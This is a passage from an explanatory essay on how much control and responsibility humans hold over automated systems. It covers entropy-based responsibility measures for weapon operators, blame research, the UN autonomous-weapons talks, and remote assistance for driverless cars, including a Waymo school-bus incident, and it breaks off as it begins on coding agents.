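It would be less fair to hold him to every word. Correcting a sentence takes time, and in conversation the other person is waiting. He left about a quarter of his sentences "mostly correct", presumably because people would get the point. If one of them seemed to insult a colleague or accept a contract, the exact wording would be weak evidence of what he meant. For a decision about money or medical treatment, someone should ask him to confirm it another way, such as by looking at "yes" or "no".

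As with the robot arm, a record of the signals and the software's scores could help to settle a dispute, but here it would also contain nearly everything the man in Card's study said at home. He can turn on a privacy mode that saves nothing, but then there would be no scores to check if a dispute arose about a private conversation.

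## A weapon operator who can only approve or abort

Unlike the man with the speech implant, who can correct a sentence before anyone hears it, the operator of a partly autonomous weapon may only be able to let an attack go ahead or stop it. Douer and Meyer apply their model of responsibility to such a weapon. It scans an area, detects objects and classifies each one as a target or a false target, which is something that resembles a target but should not be attacked, such as a civilian vehicle.

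In one version, called human in the loop, the weapon attacks only if the operator authorises it. In the other, called human on the loop, it attacks unless the operator aborts. The operator makes the final decision in both, and both complied with American and British policy when Douer and Meyer wrote. American policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy ruled out offensive weapons that could attack without involving a person.

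### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer's measure uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits. If a weapon attacks half the objects it detects and nobody can predict which half, the entropy is one bit per object. If it attacks all of them or none, there is no uncertainty and the entropy is zero. For an outcome Z with probabilities p(z):

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

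Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once we know something else. Here we want to know how uncertain an attack still is after the system has classified the object. We calculate the entropy separately for "target" and "false target", then average the two according to how often the system gives each answer:

H(Z | Y) = Σ p(y) × H(Z | Y = y)

The system's classification removes some of the total uncertainty, H(Z), and H(Z | Y) is what it leaves. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else in the weapon is random, so the operator must account for the remainder. They define the operator's causal responsibility as the remainder divided by the total:

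Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The automation variables are everything the machine senses, infers and recommends, which in this case reduce to the classification, Y. A score of 0 means anyone who saw the system's output could predict every attack without knowing what the operator thought. A score of 1 means the output would not help to predict the attacks at all.

Suppose the system classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator agrees with it 95% of the time in each direction. The weapon then attacks half the objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Whichever answer the system gives, the operator follows it with probability 0.95, so:

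H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The operator's score is 0.29. If she agrees 99% of the time, it falls to 0.08.

These figures assume that she can also order an attack on an object the system has classified as a false target, as the operator in Douer and Meyer's model can. If she can only approve or abort the attacks the system proposes, she has no influence over the half of the objects that it classifies as false targets, and her scores fall to about 0.14 and 0.04.

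### Why the score is often low

How often a sensible operator should disagree with the machine depends on how well each can tell targets from false targets. Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility score for an operator who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. Her score is below 0.2 when the machine's ability is more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it is three times hers. If she is three times as good as the machine, she is almost fully responsible.

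When the operator and the AI are equally accurate, her score is 0.4 to 0.6 if their accuracy is high and 0.6 to 0.8 if it is low, because inaccurate advice gives her less reason to change her mind.

The score also depends on whether the operator and the designer agree about which mistakes are worse. A designer who mainly fears missing a target will set the machine to classify doubtful objects as targets, and an operator who mainly fears killing civilians will then overrule it more often. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, where the machine is three times as good as the operator, she scores less than 0.1 when her priorities match the designer's, but 0.4 to 0.5 when they differ greatly.

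Douer and Meyer conclude that a person who can overrule every decision may still contribute little to the outcome, and that demands to keep a human in the loop can therefore be "misleading and futile". They expect that as machines improve, the choice will be between removing the operator, limiting the automation and keeping someone in place mainly to satisfy the rules.

### People who rely on themselves too much

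The model describes an ideal operator. To test real people, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory inspectors in the experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The items were rectangles of varying height, and the students had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green square showed what a classification system recommended. Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. For half the students, the heights of good and defective items overlapped so much that, working alone, they could at best match the weaker system. The other half saw less overlap and could match the better system.

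Douer and Meyer calculated each student's score from how closely their decisions followed the colour of the square. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student and system | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, weaker system | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weaker student, better system | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Better student, weaker system | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
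| Better student, better system | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The largest gap between prediction and measurement was for weaker students with the better system. They noticed that the system was good but still relied too much on their own judgement, and their extra responsibility came from overruling a system that was usually right. If they had followed the coloured square every time, they would have made better decisions and scored 0.

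In a second experiment, 30 students with poor information used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One matched the students' priorities. The other caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. The students' average score was 0.43 with the first system and 0.85 with the second, and they felt they contributed more with the second.

Across both experiments, the groups with higher measured scores also reported contributing more. These students judged their contribution more accurately than the people who took credit for a cursor moving at random, perhaps because they could compare the coloured square with their own decision on every trial. However, their reports depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who has heard that a weapon's software is excellent may therefore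 feel less responsible than she is.

### When noise counts as control

An operator who ignores the system and flips a coin for each object scores 1, because her decisions can't be predicted from the system's output and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to her. Yet she has no control over whether the weapon hits the right objects. The measure also understates the control of an operator who reverses every recommendation. She scores 0 because her decisions are perfectly predictable, even though every outcome is the opposite of what the system recommended.

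Good and bad supervision can also get the same score. Suppose two operators each see 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 10 are mistakes. One studies the images and stops exactly those 10, while the other is bored and stops 10 at random, which prevents 0.1 mistakes on average. Both approve 99% of the attacks, so if they treat the remaining objects alike, they get the same score.

A government that set a minimum score could make weapons more dangerous, because the easiest ways to raise the score would be to give operators a worse machine or to encourage them to overrule a good one. A high score also does not show that an operator's decisions are good, so the measure works better as a warning. If an operator almost always agrees with the machine and her score is near 0, replacing her with software that accepts every recommendation would change few outcomes, and her employer should not present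 her as the person who decides.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly address the coin problem with two measures for a single past event. One measures how far the operator's own information shaped what she should have believed. If she saw only the machine's display, it is 0. The other measures how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew:

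reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action − value of best action)

If the evidence made attacking 3 units worse than aborting, attacking would score e⁻³, or about 0.05, and aborting would score 1. An operator who decided by flipping a coin would therefore get a low score if she attacked but, by luck, a full score if she aborted. The score also depends on the size of the units. Doubling all the values lowers the score for attacking to about 0.0025, even though the situation is the same.

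### Whether one decision made the difference

The counterfactual measure, the share of 1/(k + 1) from the committee votes, gives a very different result for the operator who approves 99% of attacks. Her share is 1 for every attack she approves, however rarely she disagrees with the machine, because the attack would not have happened if she had aborted. The machine's share is also 1, because there would have been no attack if it had not proposed one.

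Both measures can be right because they measure different things. The counterfactual measure concerns whether the operator could have prevented this attack, and the entropy measure concerns how much her decisions vary once we know the machine's. A family whose house the weapon destroyed will probably care more about the counterfactual measure. A ministry deciding whether to pay for operators should consider the entropy measure and how many mistakes operators catch.

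Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced the counterfactual measure of responsibility to distinguish narrow victories from easy ones. When it is applied to weapons, adding people can reduce everyone's responsibility. If two officers both authorise an attack, each has a responsibility of 1/2 if either approval would have been enough, and 1 if the weapon needed both.

The measure counts how many changes are necessary but not how likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example with two voters, one with a block of 1,000 votes and one with a single vote. If the first voter can split the block, the second voter's share of responsibility is 1/2, because one change by the first voter could make the single vote decisive. This holds even if the first voter would never split the block so evenly. The result therefore depends heavily on which alternatives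 the person doing the calculation allows.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because blame also depends on what people knew. A person's degree of blame is their average responsibility over the situations they thought possible. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

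The display therefore affects how much the operator is to blame for the same button press and the same attack. If it gives her good reason to believe that an object is 98% likely to be a military vehicle, her degree of blame for destroying a civilian one is 0.02. If she knows from experience that such readings are wrong one time in five, her degree of blame is 0.2.

### Meaningful human control

None of these scores shows whether the weapon attacks for good reasons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, explain them as follows:

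- **Tracking:** the people and machines together must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and ignore the humidity.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, how it may affect the world and the moral issues it raises.

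If a weapon approaches soldiers who have put up their hands, a system that meets the tracking condition will hold fire because they are surrendering, whether the software or the operator recognises the gesture. The coin-flipping operator fails this condition despite her entropy score of 1, because her decisions do not depend on whether anyone has surrendered. The careful operator who stops exactly the 10 mistaken attacks helps the system meet it despite her low entropy score.

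These conditions do not require anyone to approve each attack. In principle, a weapon with no operator could meet them if it responded to the right reasons and its designers or commanders understood it well enough. People who think a human should make each decision to kill will find this too permissive. They would object even to a machine that never made a mistake, because nobody would have considered the individual it killed.

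It is also hard to decide whose reasons the weapon should track. A commander may care most about finishing an attack quickly, while a lawyer may care most about the people in the next building. To make the conditions more practical, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify the morally important situations in which a system may operate, and to match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control it. A weapon system would fail the second requirement if the operator's job description made her responsible for every civilian death but she had only seven seconds and a blurred image with which to decide.

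### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of why the blame fell on the crew. She thought the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, but no certificate covered that interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so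 only the pilots could be found at fault.

Approval buttons make this outcome more likely because they leave a record with a person's name on it. The record shows that the operator approved the attack at 14:03, but it may not show that the machine had proposed forty others in the previous hour, all of which she had rightly approved.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for setups in which a person can only let a machine proceed or halt it. The person can prevent an output but cannot change it. Someone who chooses between several options at the end has more influence, and someone who answers questions throughout the process has more still. In their example of a route planner, a driver can accept or reject one route, pick from a list, or help plan the journey from the start.

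The best design depends on more than the number of bits. Chiodo and colleagues note that twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish as many routes as a list of 2²⁰ (about a million), but only the questions are practical. Questions along the way also show the person what the machine is doing, which a final "proceed or halt" does not. Chiodo and colleagues warn that at that final step, tiredness, too much trust in the machine or a lack of courage may keep the person from halting it.

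### How people divide the blame

Elish's argument rests on case studies, but experiments suggest the pattern is real. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which people read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave the patient low priority. The participants then rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

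In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no part in them. *In the loop, out of sync* reports that people judged the nurse about equally responsible in the first two cases. When the nurse had no part, the nurse's ratings differed from those in the other two cases by at least 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed in that case, but ratings of the AI stayed almost the same in all three.

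The law and academic research often distinguish sharply between being in the loop and being on the loop. These participants did not. People may therefore judge an operator who can only intervene as if she had approved the machine's decision, even if she missed her chance to stop it because she was looking at another screen.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, although the condition explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in those ratings. It had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the nurse. This pattern is close to what Elish describes.

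In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI had disabled any it classified as unsafe, so some people could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one.

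People with one action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Counting the option to reject everything, moving from one action to two raises the most information a choice can convey from 1 bit to 1.58, and moving from two to six raises it to 2.81, but only the first increase affected how responsible people felt. Rejecting everything could not rescue the drone, and people did so less than 2% of the time, so their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having an alternative that might work.

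An operator who can stop an attack is in a better position than these participants, because stopping it may be the right thing to do. But if her commanders treat every abort as a failure, aborting may soon feel as useless to her as the second option did to the participants.

The experiment also shows that people can feel responsible for something they could not have prevented. In the last video, the drone crashed whichever action participants chose. They answered the questions about responsibility right afterwards, and those who had been given a choice still felt more responsible than those who had not. A longer menu may therefore make operators feel more responsible without giving them more control.

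Researchers disagree about whether people generally blame humans more than machines. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compares teams of two people with teams of one person and an AI. Although the tasks were identical, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. By contrast, Meier, Wylie and Laham found in two studies in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. Their scenarios included military decisions. In a third study, blaming one agent more led people to blame the other less.

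The two results may be compatible. Meier and colleagues made it clear who had behaved badly, whereas participants in the team experiments had no particular reason to blame either member. People may blame the human by default when fault is unclear. Fault is often unclear when an operator approves an attack on the wrong target, because the machine made the first mistake and the operator failed to catch it.

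People may also divide blame differently from compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. All these experiments used imaginary or simulated events, so they are better evidence of what people think is fair than of what a military court would decide.

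### What the operator sees and how long she has

A better display can give the operator better grounds for approving or aborting, but the choice still conveys only one bit of information. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that an interface gives effective control only if people can use it to achieve their aims and have had enough training. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous. If the software keeps learning, the operator's understanding of it may go out of date.

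One response is to add displays that show how the AI reached its conclusion. Puscas supports this but warns that such displays complicate the operator's job and can weaken control. An operator with ten seconds to decide may do better with one clear image of the vehicle than with six charts about the software's confidence.

Douer and Meyer's model gives the same score to an operator who must approve an attack and one who may abort it, because it leaves out time. In practice, if the operator is still thinking when time runs out, the weapon that needs approval does nothing, while the other attacks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity can make military oversight "more formal than meaningful". A weapon that needs approval is safer for bystanders when time runs out, though it may be useless against an incoming missile.

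People can also control a weapon before it is in use. Puscas describes two ways to do this. They can limit the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, and they can limit where it may operate. A commander who restricts a weapon to radar stations in an empty stretch of desert for one hour has ruled out most of the possible mistakes. That decision may do more to protect civilians than an operator's later approvals. An operator is still useful if circumstances change, for example if a family camps beside one of the radar stations.

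### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Puscas found broad agreement that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons, but what control means was among the most disputed subjects. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

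Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, without committing to make it binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports.

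In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Some observers would prefer to negotiate outside the convention, where one country could not block the others. That could produce a stronger treaty, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not sign it.

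If the negotiators write a rule on human control, a requirement that someone approve each attack would be easy to check, but armies could easily meet it with a bored operator who just presses a button. The negotiators could instead require armies to test operators in exercises that include false targets, at the speed and with the displays they would use in combat. The test would distinguish an operator who stops the 10 mistaken attacks from one who stops 10 at random. It would not reproduce the fear and confusion of battle, so operators would probably catch fewer mistakes in war than in the exercise.

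## Remote help for driverless cars

A weapon operator may have only seconds before an attack, but a driverless car can usually stop and wait for help if its software can't confidently choose what to do. People in distant offices provide the help. In remote driving, a person watches video from the car and steers and brakes it in real time. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides how to move. This is like the difference between steering a robot arm and choosing its goal, except that other road users keep moving while the person thinks.

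Most American companies say they offer only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US senator Edward Markey that nobody can steer or brake Aurora's driverless trucks from a distance. But Tesla told him that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking over only at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph.

### What Waymo's staff see and send

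Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its *Fleet response* (2024), remote staff can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. If the car reaches an odd arrangement of traffic cones, the software may send them a question about which lane the cones close. Staff can answer, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

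The software can reject remote helpers' advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software also keeps working while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone responds.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars each, too many for them to watch every journey, and Waymo does not ask them to. An assistant deals with one request, usually within seconds, and waits for the next, which may come from a different car. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

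One of Waymo's tools comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained member of the American team can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. In February 2026, Waymo said that nobody had used this tool outside training.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña, testified to a US Senate committee that month. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) describes the company's safety record and internal reviews but does not mention remote assistants. Futurism's *Splitting Hairs* reports that when senators asked about them, Peña replied that the assistants guide the cars without driving them and that their guidance is "just one additional input".

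### How much information steering needs

Control theory helps to explain why a person who sends occasional advice cannot also do the steering. Around the early 2000s, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of what is now called the data-rate theorem. It gives the least information that a controller needs to keep an unstable system under control. Suppose the system's state x changes at each time step according to:

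x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here u is the correction, and the matrices A and B describe how the system moves by itself and how it responds. The eigenvalues of A, written λ, show how much each independent pattern of error, or mode, grows per step if nobody corrects it. A mode is unstable if |λ| is 1 or more. The system can be stabilised only if the channel carries R bits per step, where:

R > Σ log₂|λ|, summed over the unstable modes

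Suppose an error doubles at every step (λ = 2) and the controller can locate a machine only to within a strip 1 m wide. Without new information, the strip is 2 m wide after one step and more than a kilometre wide after ten. A one-bit message at each step, "left half" or "right half", cuts the 2 m back to 1 m, which keeps the strip from growing but doesn't shrink it. If a gust of wind adds even a centimetre of uncertainty each time, the strip still widens without limit. Two bits can identify which quarter of the strip the machine is in, so the width falls from 1 m to 50 cm, then to 25 cm. The channel therefore has to carry more than log₂ 2, or one bit, per step.

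The limit applies to whichever link in the loop carries the least information. A remote driver needs video to see the error and a second link to send the correction, so excellent video doesn't help someone who can only press "proceed". If each yes-or-no answer takes five seconds, the person supplies at most one bit in that time and can stabilise only errors that take more than five seconds to double. Software in the car has to correct errors that grow faster.

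The theorem still allows remote driving. An ordinary car that nobody steers drifts out of its lane, but its error does not double at every step, so the minimum data rate is low. A mobile connection can carry millions of bits per second. Delay is a harder problem for a remote driver than data rate.

### What delay adds

If an error doubles at each step and the correction arrives five steps late, a 1 cm error will have grown to 32 cm. More bandwidth does not fix this, because even a perfectly detailed message describes a situation that has passed.

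Waymo gives its median one-way delay as about 150 ms for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. A remote driver would meet the delay twice, once in the video and once in the command. If both directions take equally long, the car travels this far before a command based on the picture can take effect:

| Speed | American centre (0.3 s) | Overseas centre (0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
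| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 7.8 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

Each second the person takes to react adds nearly 16 m at 35 mph, as it would for a driver in the car. The distances in the table may also explain why Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph and why Waymo's tool for reaching the shoulder moves the car at 2 mph.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance.

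Delay matters less for advice because the car's software keeps checking the road. But a request still takes seconds to complete, and a car at 35 mph covers 78 m in five seconds. An assistant can safely say which lane the cones close, since the cones will probably still be there when the car gets the answer, but a report that the crossing is clear may be false by then.

### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had stated a more general limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. In terms of entropy, if each response leaves different disturbances with different outcomes:

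H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

If a street can be blocked in eight equally likely ways, each calling for a different manoeuvre, the disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. A remote assistant who can only say "proceed" or "wait" supplies at most 1 bit, so the car's software must supply the other 2 for the car to get through every time. The data-rate theorem applies the same idea over time. An unstable system produces new uncertainty at every step, and the controller has to remove it at least as fast as it appears.

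Both results give only a minimum. An assistant with eight buttons has enough variety for the blocked street, but she will still fail if she presses the wrong one.

### Advice or steering

The companies' main argument for advice is that the car remains safe if the connection is slow or fails. Aurora's software is supposed to pull a truck off the road if nobody answers. Advice also limits what an attacker could do. Interiano points out that a hacker cannot remotely steer a truck that does not accept remote steering. And an assistant who answers questions does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours in case something goes wrong.

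Tesla says that remote steering allows a stuck car to be moved without waiting for a first responder or staff member to arrive. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to get into a Waymo and move it during a shooting in Austin, Texas. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to turn off the self-driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, which is quick for a breakdown but slow when someone needs urgent medical care.

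Critics doubt that "advice" accurately describes the assistants' role. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that providing "one additional input" is enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that when a Waymo requests help, it could count as a Level 2 vehicle for a few tens of seconds. Level 2 cars steer and control their own speed, but a human driver has to supervise them.

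Koopman's argument is too broad if it counts any input as driving. A passenger who tells a human driver "it's clear on your side" provides an input without becoming the driver. But if the driver cannot see that side and pulls out because of what the passenger said, the passenger had considerable control over what happened. Whether a remote assistant is more like a driver or a helpful passenger therefore depends on how often the assistant's answers change what the car does.

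The companies have not published the figures needed to settle this. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help and what proportion of sessions change the car's plan, and all seven declined to say how often staff intervene. Waymo told him that the number of requests is a poor guide to its software, because the car resolves most of them alone. That objection is fair for the raw count, but it doesn't apply to the proportion of sessions that change the plan, which Waymo withheld as a trade secret.

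### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. None of the vehicles hit anyone.

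The companies say that their software ignores dangerous advice, but Markey's report cites this incident as a reason to doubt them. Their claim is more convincing when the advice is a suggested path than when it is an answer to a factual question. The software can check a path against what its sensors detect, such as an approaching cyclist. But it presumably sent the question about the bus because the sensor data had not settled it, so it had little to check the answer against.

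Suppose the software put the odds that the signals were active at 4 to 1, and treated assistants' answers as 99% accurate. By Bayes' rule, a "No" would change this to odds of about 25 to 1 that the signals were off. Here, one bit from a trusted person overrides fairly good evidence from the machine, whereas with the speller, a strong prior could override the user's weak signal.

Waiting unnecessarily for a bus wastes a minute or so, but passing one could kill a child, so a more cautious design could have the software ask a second assistant before acting on a "No". Both assistants would see the same video and might make the same mistake, but a careless answer or a slip of the mouse would be less likely to move the car.

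A slow connection and the lack of an American driving licence, both also raised in Markey's report as possible factors, seem unlikely to have contributed. The assistant worked in the United States, while the report's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the assistant's answer.

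The NTSB did not name a cause in its account, but School Bus Fleet (2026), a trade magazine, attributed the incident to "a remote assistance error". A later article in the magazine said that a human safety operator had failed to intervene. That description is wrong because the assistant's job was to answer a question, not to watch the car and take over. Describing the assistant this way could make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

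The authorities have focused on the company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic law purposes, wherever that owner is. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, has treated the school bus incidents as a possible defect in the vehicles. Waymo finished rolling out a software update to address the problem on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the assistant's wrong answer.

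In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency is examining whether Waymo's software update was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after it, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

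Waymo's role is worth examining even if the remote assistant answered carelessly, because the company wrote the question, trained the assistant and decided how much the answer would affect the car's behavior. Its engineers could also replay the recording with "Yes" in place of "No" to see whether the car would have waited.

### Answers that came too late

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop,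 but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that some answers came late.

All the cars share the remote team's bandwidth. If 70 assistants take ten seconds per request, they can answer 420 requests a minute. That may be enough on a normal day, when problems are scattered. But if 1,000 cars request help with dark traffic lights within a minute, 580 are still waiting when the minute ends. The waiting cars can block the streets, even though each has met its own criteria for a safe stop.

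No individual assistant could reasonably be blamed for a queue that long. California makes the companies responsible for answering emergency calls. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to staff a dedicated line for emergency officials, and someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds.

### What the law requires of remote staff

California's definitions follow the distinction between steering and advice. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, part of a set of rules adopted in April 2026, defines a remote driver as someone who performs some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant provides information or advice and can give the car new goals or tasks. Someone who steered a car at 10 mph, as Tesla allows, would be a remote driver. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify because the person starts the movement but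 the steering angles are fixed.

Both need training and a valid driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no points for negligent driving. The California State Assembly paper notes that a foreign licence is enough, so the work can be done abroad. Manufacturers must report average and maximum delays and how they tested the system's ability to cope with them.

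If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police can send a notice to the manufacturer. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that this power took effect in July 2026 and that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

Germany has separate laws for advising a car remotely and steering it remotely. The Road Traffic Act allows driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor must assess these proposals when the car sends them, and must contact the passengers if the car makes a safety stop. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. German law thus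 requires the ability to refuse that Waymo presents as a design feature.

Remote driving became legal on German public roads on 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that a remote driver has the same duties as one in the driver's seat, may drive only one car at a time and must be in Germany. The company that operates the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable for accidents even if it was not at fault. A victim can therefore claim compensation without first proving whether the driver, the software or the connection failed.

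The United Kingdom has passed its main law on self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. So a car would not count as self-driving if a person in a distant office watched the road, ready to brake, but it still could if that person only responded to its requests for help.

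The Act places most duties on companies. An authorised company, often the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives. On journeys where nobody in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act did not create a licensing system for remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales had recommended one in 2023, along with a ban on driving British cars from abroad. It also advised that remote drivers should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

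The assistant in the school bus case would not be the driver under any of the three systems. If the car had hit a child, the family's claim would probably be against a company or its insurer. The assistant could still be personally negligent, for example if the video clearly showed the flashing lights and they answered without looking. It would be harder to call them negligent if the image was poor and the only choices were "yes" and "no".

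## A short instruction to a coding agent

A remote assistant answers questions framed by the car's software, whereas the user of a coding agent gives the first instruction. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and check the results for minutes or hours without further input. The owner of an online shop might type "make the checkout page load faster" and come back from lunch to find that the agent has changed forty files, though she chose very few of the changes herself.

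### Giving an order to a computer

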